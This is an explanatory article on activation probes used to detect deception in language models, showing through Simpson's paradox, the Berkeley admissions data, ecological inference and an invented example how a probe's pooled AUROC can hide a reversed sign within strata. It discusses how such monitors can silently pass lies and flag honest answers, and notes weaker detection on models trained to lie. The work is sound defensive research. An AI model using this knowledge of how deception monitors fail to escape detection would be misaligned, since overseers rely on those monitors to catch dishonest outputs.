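# When pooled activation probes reverse sign across hidden subpopulations of inputs

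## What an activation probe is and what a reversed sign means

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the internal state of a language model to predict some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true or an answer is deceptive. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the language model. Using a second language model to check the first one's output adds computation and delay, whereas *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains that a probe reuses numbers the first model has already computed and can score each piece of text as it comes out. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its Gemini models to catch attempted cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Deception is harder to detect, but the research group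 FAR.AI reports in *SynthDeception* (2026) that probes can outperform monitors built on frontier models that see only what an AI agent does.

A probe can look accurate on a large mixed collection of inputs yet rank examples backwards on one kind of input, or even on every kind taken separately. On those inputs, a deception probe gives honest answers higher deception scores than lies. The reversal doesn't show in the overall accuracy figure.

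### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers also copy information from one token's stream into another's, so the vector at the full stop of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

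For probing, an activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. It is 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. A 200-token answer from a model with 80 layers produces 16,000 such vectors, so a researcher has to choose which to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes raw activations as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to a human reader.

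In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio proposed training linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of a neural network to measure how well a flat boundary separates the classes at each depth. They deliberately restricted the probes to flat boundaries so that a probe could only pick up what already lies along a direction in the activations. A more flexible classifier might work out the concept for itself from other features, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the model.

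### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe computes a score

s = w · h + b,

where h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each number in h by the matching number in w and add up the products. The vector w is the probe direction, and apart from the constant and the scale of w, the score measures how far the activation lies along it. Everything the probe has learned sits in w and b.

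The simplest way to get w is the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the deceptive examples averaged (3, 1) while the honest ones averaged (1, 0). Then w = (2, 1). With b = 0, a new activation (2, 2) scores 2·2 + 1·2 = 6, and (0, 1) scores 1. The midpoint between the two averages scores 4.5, so a cut-off there classifies the first activation as deceptive and the second as honest. The researcher chooses which class counts as positive. Truth probes usually give high scores to true statements, and deception probes usually give them to lies, so "the wrong sign" means wrong relative to that choice.

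Logistic regression searches for w and b instead of computing them from two averages. *Telling FIBS* (2026), the FAR.AI paper behind the result on monitors above, writes the quantity to minimise as the average over the training examples of

log(1 + e^(−ys)),

where y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. For a falsehood with a score of 3 this loss is about 0.05; at a score of 0 it is 0.69, and at −3 it is 3.05. Confident mistakes dominate the sum, and the search moves w and b to get rid of them.

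The two methods can return different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark give a hypothetical case in which truth lies along one direction and another feature lies along a second direction that is not at right angles to it. The statements vary in that feature regardless of whether they are true. The difference of means recovers the truth direction. If a flat boundary can separate the data perfectly, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the other feature's interference. This tilt helps on new data of the same kind, and for that situation Marks and Tegmark add a similar correction to their own method. They multiply by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which turns the method into linear discriminant analysis.

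The evidence is mixed on whether the tilt hurts a probe on other kinds of data. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes carried over to other datasets about as well as the alternatives. Ying and colleagues compared how well probes from all three methods worked when trained on one kind of true and false statement and tested on others, and they chose logistic regression. Difference-of-means and logistic regression both only find a direction that separates the labels in the fitting data. If the lies in that data differ from the honest answers in topic as well as in honesty, some of the topic can end up in w.

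Training a probe involves a few more choices. For its deception probes, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) took activations at layer 20, rescaled them to zero mean and unit variance, averaged them over all the tokens of each response except the last five, and ran logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

### Four lies, four honest answers

Researchers mostly grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

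In this example, a deception probe scores eight answers. The four deceptive answers score 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.2, and the four honest ones score 1.1, 0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. Pairing each deceptive answer with each honest one gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The table shows the number of pairs in which the deceptive answer scores higher, first for these scores and then for the same scores multiplied by −1.

| Deceptive score | Honest scores below it | Same score × −1 | Honest scores × −1 below it |
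| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | 4 | −2.1 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3 | −0.9 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **13 of 16** | | **3 of 16** |

The AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. After the change of sign, it is 3/16, or about 0.19. Multiplying the scores by −1 reverses the order within every pair and leaves ties as ties, so an AUROC of a always becomes 1 − a.

An AUROC clearly below 0.5 is an inversion. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) concludes that an inverted probe has not lost the information. A probe at 0.19 separates lies from honest answers as well as one at 0.81 if you know to flip its sign, whereas a probe at 0.5 is useless with either sign.

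For someone who takes the label at face value, though, the inverted probe is worse than having no probe. Suppose an operator sets an alarm to go off at any score above 0. With the original scores, the alarm flags all four lies and two honest answers. With the reversed scores, it still flags two honest answers but none of the lies.

The AUROC has to be clearly below 0.5 to suggest a reversed sign, because a small sample can produce a low value by chance. If scores were unrelated to honesty, 7 of the 70 possible orderings of four lies and four honest answers would give an AUROC of 3/16 or lower, so one useless probe in ten would score that low. The standard deviation of chance results is about 0.22 with four examples in each class and about 0.05 with 75 in each. An AUROC of 0.45 on a small test set is therefore no reason to infer a reversed sign.

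Medical statisticians have long seen AUROCs below 0.5 and mostly treat them as clerical errors. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, tell clinicians that such a value can mean someone set the software to treat high readings as a sign of disease when low readings are the sign, and that the remedy is to switch the direction of the test. *Detecting sleep apnea using non-linear measures of heart rate variability* makes this switch automatically, replacing every AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value so that all the markers in the study are comparable.

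Subtracting scores below 0.5 from 1 is reasonable for a marker that is related to the disease in the same direction in every patient. For a probe, it can hide a sign reversal. A probe that scores 0.9 on one kind of input and 0.1 on another would appear in the results as 0.9 on both.

### Strata, pooling and token averaging

A stratum is a subgroup of inputs that share a property, such as a topic, format, speaker, or instruction in the prompt. A stratum is hidden if it affects the result but nobody recorded it in the data. For example, a file might contain a thousand transcripts labelled honest or deceptive, some from role-play and some from questions about science, with no column for the source. The source may be obvious from the transcripts, and the activations probably encode it, but a researcher can't compute an AUROC for each source without first labelling the transcripts by source.

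Pooling means fitting a probe, scoring it, or both, on several strata together. Pooling at the scoring step changes which pairs of answers the AUROC compares. If each of two strata supplies half of the lies and half of the honest answers, then half of the pairs in the pooled AUROC match a lie from one stratum with an honest answer from the other. The AUROC of a single stratum includes no such pairs. The pooled AUROC can therefore depend on whether role-play transcripts generally score higher than science transcripts, regardless of which answers are lies.

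The word has another meaning in the same literature, and the two are easy to mix up. When Kramár and colleagues write of a "mean pooled" linear probe, they mean that it averages over the tokens of one input. Token averaging is the better name for this. It gives one score for a text of any length,

s = (1/n) Σ w · hⱼ + b,

where hⱼ is the activation at token j of n. Because the score is linear, averaging the token scores gives the same answer as scoring the average activation. Researchers differ on how to do it in training: Ying and colleagues tried the last token alone, the average over all tokens, and every token as a separate example, before settling on the average. None of this mixes one input with another, so token averaging cannot produce the cross-stratum comparisons that pooling does.

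### Three kinds of reversal

In a Simpson reversal, the pooled association has one sign and the association within every stratum has the other. For a probe, that would mean a pooled AUROC above 0.5 and an AUROC below 0.5 in each stratum, or the opposite. In the first case, flipping the probe's sign would correct the ranking within every stratum but push the pooled AUROC below 0.5. The name comes from Simpson's paradox in statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of patients died in Italy than in China overall, but the share was larger in China within every age group. The encyclopedia's formal definition also covers cases where the association vanishes, either in the pooled data or within the strata, instead of changing sign.

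A qualitative interaction occurs when an association is positive in some strata and negative in others. The term comes from clinical trials, and the introduction to the statistics package *Quint* illustrates it with a treatment A that works better than B for some groups of patients and worse for others. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a qualitative interaction in a factuality probe. During a long conversation about whether the model is conscious, the probe kept ranking general science questions correctly, but its ranking of questions about the model's consciousness reversed. Changing the probe's sign would correct the ranking in one stratum but reverse it in the other. The pooled AUROC may take any value, depending largely on how many examples each stratum contributes.

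Transfer inversion occurs when a probe works on the stratum it was fitted on but reverses sign on another. Jayabahu fitted a truth probe on trials in which a model answered an ally truthfully. On trials in which the same model lied to a rival, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs. Transfer inversion overlaps with qualitative interaction, since such a probe has opposite signs in the two strata. It differs in that the second stratum was missing from the fitting data, so testing the probe on held-out examples from the first stratum won't reveal the reversal.

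A deception monitor is exposed to this by design, because its developers fit it on known lies and then run it on outputs whose honesty nobody has checked. An inverted probe would pass the lies and flag the honest answers, and the developers would have no labels to show them the error. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that activation-based lie detectors performed much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. This drop need not mean that the probes inverted, but the trained models are closer to what a deception monitor has to catch.

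## University admissions and state literacy: how pooling reverses an association

Statisticians found these reversals in data about people long before anyone fitted a probe to a language model. Karl Pearson described an early form in 1899, and George Udny Yule pointed out in 1903 that two traits can be unrelated within each group and still be associated in the mixture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sleeping in one's clothes and waking up with a headache, which are associated in the population as a whole but not among people who drank the same amount the night before.

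In 1951 Edward Simpson, after whom the paradox is named, published a table of 52 patients. Half of the treated patients recovered (20 of 40) and so did half of the untreated ones (6 of 12), so the treatment appears to have no effect. But among the men, 8 of 13 treated patients recovered (62%), compared with 4 of 7 untreated (57%). Among the women, 12 of 27 treated patients recovered (44%), compared with 2 of 5 untreated (40%). The treatment's advantage disappears in the total because women recovered less often than men, and women made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

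Pooling can reverse an association only if the stratum is related to both variables. If doctors had treated the same proportion of men as of women, no reversal could have occurred, however much recovery rates differed between the sexes. In a large trial, random assignment makes these proportions nearly equal.

### Berkeley, 1973

In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the 4,321 women. Chance was unlikely to explain so large a gap. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) looked for the departments responsible and found that four of the 85 had a statistically significant bias against women and six had one against men.

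In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) give the figures for the six largest departments, which drew over a third of all applicants. They describe these departments as typical of the campus, except that their pooled gap looks worse than the campus-wide gap.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's lead in points | Men applying | Women applying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
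| A | 62% | 82% | +20 | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | +5 | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | −3 | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | +2 | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | −4 | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | +1 | 373 | 341 |
| **Total** | **45%** | **30%** | **−15** | **2,691** | **1,835** |

Each sex's pooled rate is an average of its six departmental rates, weighted by where that sex applied. For the men this is

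0.31 × 62% + 0.21 × 63% + 0.12 × 37% + 0.15 × 33% + 0.07 × 28% + 0.14 × 6% ≈ 45%,

and for the women

0.06 × 82% + 0.01 × 68% + 0.32 × 34% + 0.20 × 35% + 0.21 × 24% + 0.19 × 7% ≈ 30%.

Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Just over half of the men applied to one of them, compared with 7% of the women. If the women had kept their own admission rate in each department but applied to the departments in the same proportions as the men, their pooled admission rate would have been 51%.

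Freedman and colleagues make a fairer comparison by weighting each department's admission rates for men and women by its share of all applicants. The overall rate is then 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of this 4-point difference comes from department A, which received about a fifth of the applications and had an admission rate 20 points higher for women than for men.

Textbooks use Berkeley as the standard example of a Simpson reversal, but it isn't one in the strict sense, because men still did better in departments C and E, by 3 and 4 points. Nor is it good evidence of a qualitative interaction. Outside department A, no gap is much larger than its standard error, so the figures are compatible with the other five departments treating men and women alike.

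### Splitting a covariance in two

The same arithmetic works for any two variables X and Y, including ones that aren't yes-or-no. Their covariance is the average of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ), where x̄ and ȳ are the overall means. It has the same sign as the correlation. Suppose the data fall into groups, and group j has means x̄ⱼ and ȳⱼ and contains a share pⱼ of the observations. Each deviation from the overall mean can be written as a deviation from the group's mean plus the group's own deviation:

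x − x̄ = (x − x̄ⱼ) + (x̄ⱼ − x̄),

and likewise for y. Multiplying the two sums gives four products. Two of them combine a deviation inside the group with a constant for that group, and these average to zero because deviations from a group's own mean always do. What remains is

Cov(X, Y) = Σ pⱼ Covⱼ(X, Y) + Σ pⱼ (x̄ⱼ − x̄)(ȳⱼ − ȳ).

The within-group part averages the covariances inside the groups. The between-group part depends only on the groups' means and sizes. If the two parts have opposite signs, the one with the larger absolute value determines the sign of the total.

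When X is a label that takes the values 0 and 1, the covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the mean of Y where X is 1 and the mean of Y where X is 0. Here q is the share of ones. Dividing by q(1 − q) therefore splits a difference of means into the same two parts. For Berkeley, let X be 1 for a man and Y be 1 for an admission. The gap in the six departments is 14.2 points before rounding. The between-department part contributes +15.5 points and the within-department part −1.3. (The −1.3 is smaller than the 4 points above because the covariance gives little weight to a department whose applicants are nearly all of one sex, as in A.)

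For a deception probe, X is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, and Y is the probe's score. The difference between the average scores of lies and honest answers then has a within-stratum part and a between-stratum part. When the probe is fitted, each entry of a difference-of-means direction w is also a difference between two averages, so it splits the same way, and topic differences enter w through the between-stratum part. When lies make up the same share of every stratum, every x̄ⱼ equals x̄ and the between-stratum part is zero.

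### Foreign birth and illiteracy in 1930

Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), compared correlations across people with correlations across places. In the 1930 United States census, 9.9% of foreign-born people aged ten or over were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. Across the 97 million individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118. When Robinson instead correlated the percentage of foreign-born people in each state with the percentage of illiterate people, the result was −0.526. Across the Census Bureau's nine larger divisions, it was −0.619. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and that the correlation across states should be −0.46, which is still negative.

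Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. An invented example with two states of 1,000 people each reproduces the effect.

| State | Foreign-born | Illiterate among them | Native-born | Illiterate among them | Illiterate overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 300 | 30 (10%) | 700 | 14 (2%) | 4.4% |
| South | 20 | 3 (15%) | 980 | 98 (10%) | 10.1% |
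| **Both** | **320** | **33 (10.3%)** | **1,680** | **112 (6.7%)** | **7.3%** |

In both states the foreign-born are more often illiterate, yet the state with the larger foreign-born share has less illiteracy. The covariance between being foreign-born and being illiterate is +0.0089 within states and −0.0040 between states, for a total of +0.0049 across individuals. A correlation across states uses only the state averages, so with these two states it is −1.

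Robinson compares the total association with its between-group part, while the Berkeley puzzle comes from comparing the total with the association within groups. In the census data, the within-state part was larger, so pooling individuals across the country preserved the right sign, and the error would come from reading state averages as facts about people. At Berkeley, the between-department part was larger, so the pooled figure was misleading.

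It may seem odd that a correlation of −0.526 between states leaves so little trace in the total. Rearranged, Robinson's formula is

r = uv · rₑ + √(1 − u²) · √(1 − v²) · rᵢ,

where r is the correlation across all individuals, rₑ the correlation across states and rᵢ the correlation inside states. The shares of variance that lie between states are u² for foreign birth and v² for illiteracy. Most of the variation in whether a person can read is between neighbours, so u and v are small. If both were 0.3, the state correlation would get a weight of only 0.09 and pull the total down by about 0.05. A correlation of 0.18 inside states would then be enough to produce +0.118.

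Merging small areas into larger ones averages away more of the individual variation and usually makes the correlation stronger. Robinson found a correlation between being Black and being illiterate of 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine census divisions. Similarly, in a plot of each dataset's average probe score against its share of lies, the points could fall almost on a straight line even if the probe ranked individual answers poorly or backwards.

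### What totals can reveal about individuals

Robinson concluded that correlations across areas cannot substitute for correlations across people, but researchers often have only area-level data. For example, American election officials report votes by precinct, while courts hearing voting-rights cases want to know how Black and white residents voted. Inferring individual behaviour from group totals is called ecological inference.

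For one precinct, let X be the share of voters who are Black, T the share of all voters who chose a certain candidate, and b and w the candidate's support among Black and other voters. Then

T = Xb + (1 − X)w.

X and T are public. Each precinct therefore supplies one equation with two unknowns, and adding precincts adds unknowns twice as fast as equations.

The equation does rule out some answers. Duncan and Davis noted in 1953 that w has to lie between 0 and 1, which limits b. McCue (1999), in *The Statistical Foundations of the "EI" Method*, writes the limits as

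max(0, (T − (1 − X))/X) ≤ b ≤ min(1, T/X).

Robinson's census tables include the true illiteracy rate for each group, so they can be used to check how much the totals alone reveal. New England had 6,702,000 people aged ten or over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 illiterate. These totals put the illiteracy rate of white residents between 2.5% and 3.7%, and the true rate was 3.6%. For Black residents the same totals allow anything from 0 to 100%, and the true rate was 5.3%. Totals narrow the possible rates much more for a group that makes up nearly the whole population than for a small one. For foreign birth, the national totals limit illiteracy to between 0 and 29.6% among immigrants and between 0 and 4.7% among the native-born. Either group could have had the higher rate, so the totals don't determine even the sign of the association.

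Getting a single number requires an assumption. In 1953, Leo Goodman proposed rewriting the equation as T = w + (b − w)X. If b and w are the same in every precinct (the constancy assumption), all the precincts fall on one straight line, and a regression of T on X recovers both. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, prove that a weaker assumption is enough, under which b and w may vary from place to place as long as the variation is unrelated to the precinct's size and racial make-up.

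The invented states above violate even the weaker version, because native-born illiteracy is 2% where immigrants are common and 10% where they are rare. Goodman's line through those two points puts illiteracy at 10.5% among the native-born and at −10% among immigrants. The negative rate reveals the failure here, but often there is no such sign. Kuriwaki and McCartan give the example of George Wallace, the segregationist former governor of Alabama who ran for president in 1968. Wallace got fewer votes in counties with more Black residents in South Carolina but more votes in such counties in North Carolina, where a regression would make Black voters some of his strongest supporters. In an academic survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. White voters in North Carolina supported Wallace more heavily in counties with more Black residents.

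King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, combines the regression with the bounds. He treats each precinct's pair (b, w) as a draw from one two-dimensional normal distribution, cut off so that both numbers stay between 0 and 1, and estimates that distribution's five parameters from all the precincts together. A precinct's own totals confine its pair to a line segment, and its estimate is an average over that segment, weighted by the fitted distribution. Precinct estimates can be combined into district estimates. None of these estimates can fall outside the bounds, whereas older methods could produce estimates such as −20% of African Americans having voted. King concedes that no method can always be accurate without individual data, and he supplies diagnostic checks for the assumptions.

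Freedman, Klein, Ostland and Roberts (1998) tested King's method on data for which they knew the true answers. It did no better than Goodman's regression, and a crude rule that assigns both groups in a neighbourhood the same behaviour did better than either. They also found that King's diagnostics failed to distinguish the method's successes from its failures. King replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999) that they had misrepresented his work, and each side accused the other of refusing to share data. McCue argues that King truncates the normal distribution at the wrong step of the derivation, and that the refined precinct estimates are unlikely to improve the district totals, which are what most users want.

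The dispute over diagnostics matters less than the shared assumption. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which the true value of b was 0.5 and the assumption held. Goodman's regression gave 0.509 and King's method 0.511. When they added one precinct with a very different racial make-up and voting pattern, the regression was off by more than 40 percentage points, and King's method was not much better. Adding a variable that distinguished the odd precinct corrected the regression, but a suitable variable may not exist. For the Wallace vote, a natural choice is the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860, but it is so closely correlated with the county's later Black population that it leaves the regression almost no variation to use. On real data with known answers, Kuriwaki and McCartan found that all the methods tended to exaggerate racial polarisation, even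 with extra variables.

Someone who evaluates a probe on a mixed file knows the pooled association exactly but usually doesn't know the strata. This differs from the problem of an election analyst, who knows the precincts and is missing the link between race and vote. Without new data, either of them can fill the gap only by making an assumption that the available data can't fully check.

### When to stratify

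Even with the strata recorded, an analyst has to decide which figure answers the question. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal reasoning, argues that this depends on what causes what. In Simpson's table, a patient's sex may affect both the chance of getting the treatment and the chance of recovery. A common cause of this kind is a confounder. The remedy is to compare treated with untreated patients inside each stratum and weight the results by the strata's shares of the whole population:

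P(recovery if treated) = Σ P(recovery | treated, stratum) × P(stratum).

With 20 men and 32 women, this gives 51% for treatment and 47% without it. A doctor should prescribe it.

Suppose the same 52 patients, with the same numbers, were instead divided by whether their blood pressure was low or high a week after treatment began. The treatment could have changed their blood pressure by then. The stratum with poorer recovery contains 27 of the 40 treated patients and 5 of the 12 untreated ones. Blood pressure is then a mediator, a step on the path from treatment to outcome. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure would leave out the harm the drug does by raising it. If nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery, the pooled result of 50% against 50% is correct and the drug has no net benefit.

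The tables are identical in the two stories, so no calculation on them could show which story is true. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mediator could have generated any data that a confounder could have.

School results provide a real case in which the strata mislead. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, but it fell in every group of students with the same school grades. Among those with an A, for example, it fell from 575 to 565. The group averages fell because schools had become more generous with grades, not because students as a whole had got worse. When the best B students moved up to an A−, they lowered the average of both the group they left and the group they joined.

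Stratifying can also create an association that wasn't there. Suppose 400 people apply to a college. Of these, 100 have both good grades and athletic talent, 100 have only good grades, 100 have only athletic talent, and 100 have neither, so the two traits are unrelated among applicants. The college admits everyone with at least one of them. Among admitted students, half of those with good grades have athletic talent, compared with all of those without good grades. Admission is a collider, a common effect of the two traits, and looking only at admitted students makes grades and talent appear negatively associated.

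Pearl's back-door criterion covers all these cases with two conditions. First, none of the stratifying variables may be an effect of the supposed cause. Second, together they must block every path between cause and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. A common cause creates such a path, and stratifying on the common cause blocks it.

Berkeley is a harder case under this criterion because an applicant's sex may influence the choice of department. That would make department a mediator, and the criterion would then rule out stratifying by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the stratified figure because the complaint was about discrimination by departments, which concerns the direct effect of sex on an admission decision, not its effect through the choice of department. The pooled 35% is the relevant number for how likely women were to get a place at Berkeley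 at all. Even the direct effect is uncertain. If mathematical preparation influenced both where people applied and whether they got in, department is also a collider, and men and women in the same department may differ in preparation.

The same reasoning applies to a deception probe, with lying as the cause and the score as the outcome. If the researcher used role-play prompts to elicit most of the lies, the prompt is a confounder because it affects both the label and the activations, so the relevant AUROC is the one within each type of prompt. Answer length may instead be a mediator. If lying makes answers longer and longer answers score higher, comparing only answers of equal length removes part of the effect of lying. Keeping only the transcripts that either the probe or a human reviewer flagged would select on a collider.

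A split also needs a reason because data can be divided in many ways. Pavlides and Perlman estimated in 2009 that fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables show a reversal, but an algorithm searching a large dataset may try thousands of splits and find some reversals by chance.

Pearl's rule assumes that the aim is to learn about causes. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues objected in 2011 that reversals also occur where no causation is involved. Big marbles may be red more often than small ones in each of two bags, but less often when the bags are combined in a box. A person betting on the color of a marble from the box, knowing only its size, should use the pooled proportions. A monitor's operator is in the same position if the monitor will run on exactly the mixture in the test file and nobody can tell the strata apart, but deployment rarely preserves the mixture. If role-play made up half of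 the test file and makes up a tenth of the traffic, the pooled AUROC can change or even cross 0.5 although the scores within each stratum are distributed exactly as before.

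## A constructed deception probe that is right overall and wrong in every group

Suppose a developer builds a deception probe from persona dialogues, in which the model plays a character, and question-answering transcripts, in which it answers factual questions. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, let each activation be a single number. All the figures are invented.

| Stratum | Deceptive average | Honest average | Share of all deceptive examples | Share of all honest examples |
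| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona dialogues | 2 | 3 | 90% | 10% |
| Question answering | −1 | 0 | 10% | 90% |

The file has equal numbers of deceptive and honest examples. Within each stratum and class, the activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The uneven shares easily arise because it is convenient to elicit lies through role-play and honest answers through factual questions.

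In both strata, deceptive answers lie one unit below honest ones, so a good probe would score lower activations as more deceptive. The developer fits a difference-of-means probe. The deceptive examples average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7, and the honest ones 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3. The difference is +1.4, so the probe scores higher activations as more deceptive. Its AUROC is 0.82 on the whole file and 0.08 in each stratum.

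### Where the +1.4 comes from

Let a_s be the share of all deceptive examples that come from stratum s, and b_s the share of all honest examples. Let d_s be the stratum's class difference (deceptive mean minus honest mean) and m_s the midpoint of its two class means. The deceptive mean in the stratum is then m_s + d_s/2 and the honest mean is m_s − d_s/2, so the pooled difference is

Σ a_s (m_s + d_s/2) − Σ b_s (m_s − d_s/2) = Σ ½(a_s + b_s) · d_s + Σ (a_s − b_s) · m_s.

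The first sum is the signal within strata, an average of the class differences with weights that add up to 1. The second sum is composition. It depends on where the strata lie and on how unevenly they supply the two classes, and it would be the same if no stratum contained any difference between lies and honest answers. In the example, the signal is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1,

and the composition is

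0.8 × 2.5 + (−0.8) × (−0.5) = +2.4.

Demographers have used this formula since 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa published it to split the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to age structure and a part due to the rates at each age. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that it is a special case of a regression method economists use to study wage gaps. The split is exact, but not the only one possible. The covariance decomposition, for instance, gives less weight to lopsided strata and divides the same 1.4 into −0.36 and +1.76.

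The composition term vanishes if each stratum makes up the same share of both classes, as does the between-stratum part of the covariance. The pooled difference is then an average of the d_s and can't have the opposite sign to all of them, which rules out a Simpson reversal in the means. A qualitative interaction can still mislead, because a large stratum with a positive d_s can outweigh a smaller one with a negative d_s. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) likewise treats imbalance and differing effects as separate sources of Simpson's paradox.

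### Which pairs the pooled AUROC counts

The AUROC has its own decomposition. Write AUROC(s, t) for the probability that a deceptive example from stratum s scores above an honest example from stratum t. A random deceptive example comes from s with probability a_s and a random honest one from t with probability b_t, so

pooled AUROC = Σ_s Σ_t a_s · b_t · AUROC(s, t).

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) states this identity for groups of people. For the constructed probe, the identity has four terms.

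| Deceptive example from | Honest example from | Share of pairs | Deceptive scores higher | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | Persona | 0.09 | 0.079 | 0.007 |
| Persona | Questions | 0.81 | 0.998 | 0.808 |
| Questions | Persona | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Questions | Questions | 0.09 | 0.079 | 0.007 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | **0.82** |

The fourth column follows from the normal distribution. In the first row, for example, the deceptive average is 1 below the honest one, and the difference between two random draws, one from each class, has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71. The deceptive draw is therefore higher with probability Φ(−1/0.71) ≈ 0.08, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

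Only 18% of the pairs compare answers of the same kind. Another 81% compare a lie told in character with an honest answer to a factual question, and the probe gets nearly all of those right because it detects persona dialogues. A classifier that gave every persona dialogue a score of 1 and every factual answer a score of 0 would rank those 81% correctly and tie on the 18%, for an AUROC of 0.90. That is higher than the probe's AUROC, even though the classifier's scores contain no information about honesty within either group.

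Real scores also have large gaps between the terms. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Within each race, the model ranked people who did not reoffend above violent reoffenders about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants. But it ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend above white violent reoffenders only 60% of the time, while it ranked white defendants who did not reoffend above Black violent reoffenders 81% of the time.

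The cross-stratum pairs can also make a good score look poor. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks perfectly within every group but puts all of one group's scores above all of the next group's. With two groups of equal size, each half positive, its pooled AUROC is 0.75, and with ten it is 0.55. They also compared 35 methods for predicting which answers from a 12-billion-parameter language model were wrong. In 239 of the 595 possible pairings, one method beat the other on each of four question-answering tasks. For 66 of these, the other method scored higher on some mixture of the tasks. Reversing the ranking of two methods is a milder fault than giving a single probe the wrong sign. Many of the reversals also depended on how the researchers marked answers as correct. Of 62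 such reversals found in one half of the data, 13 also appeared in the other half under all three marking schemes.

All 66 disappeared when Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each raw score with its rank within its own task. The same step lowers the constructed probe's pooled AUROC from 0.82 to 0.35, which is below 0.5, as the AUROC is within every group. But ranking within groups is possible only if someone has recorded which group each input belongs to.

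### Changing the shares

Suppose the developer now freezes the probe and tests it on files with other mixtures. Persona dialogues supply a share a of the deceptive examples and 1 − a of the honest ones, and question answering supplies the rest. The distributions within each stratum stay the same. The pooled difference is then 6a − 4.

| Persona share of deceptive examples | Pooled difference | Pooled AUROC | AUROC in each stratum |
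| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | +1.4 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 80% | +0.8 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 70% | +0.2 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 60% | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 50% | −1.0 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 10% | −3.4 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

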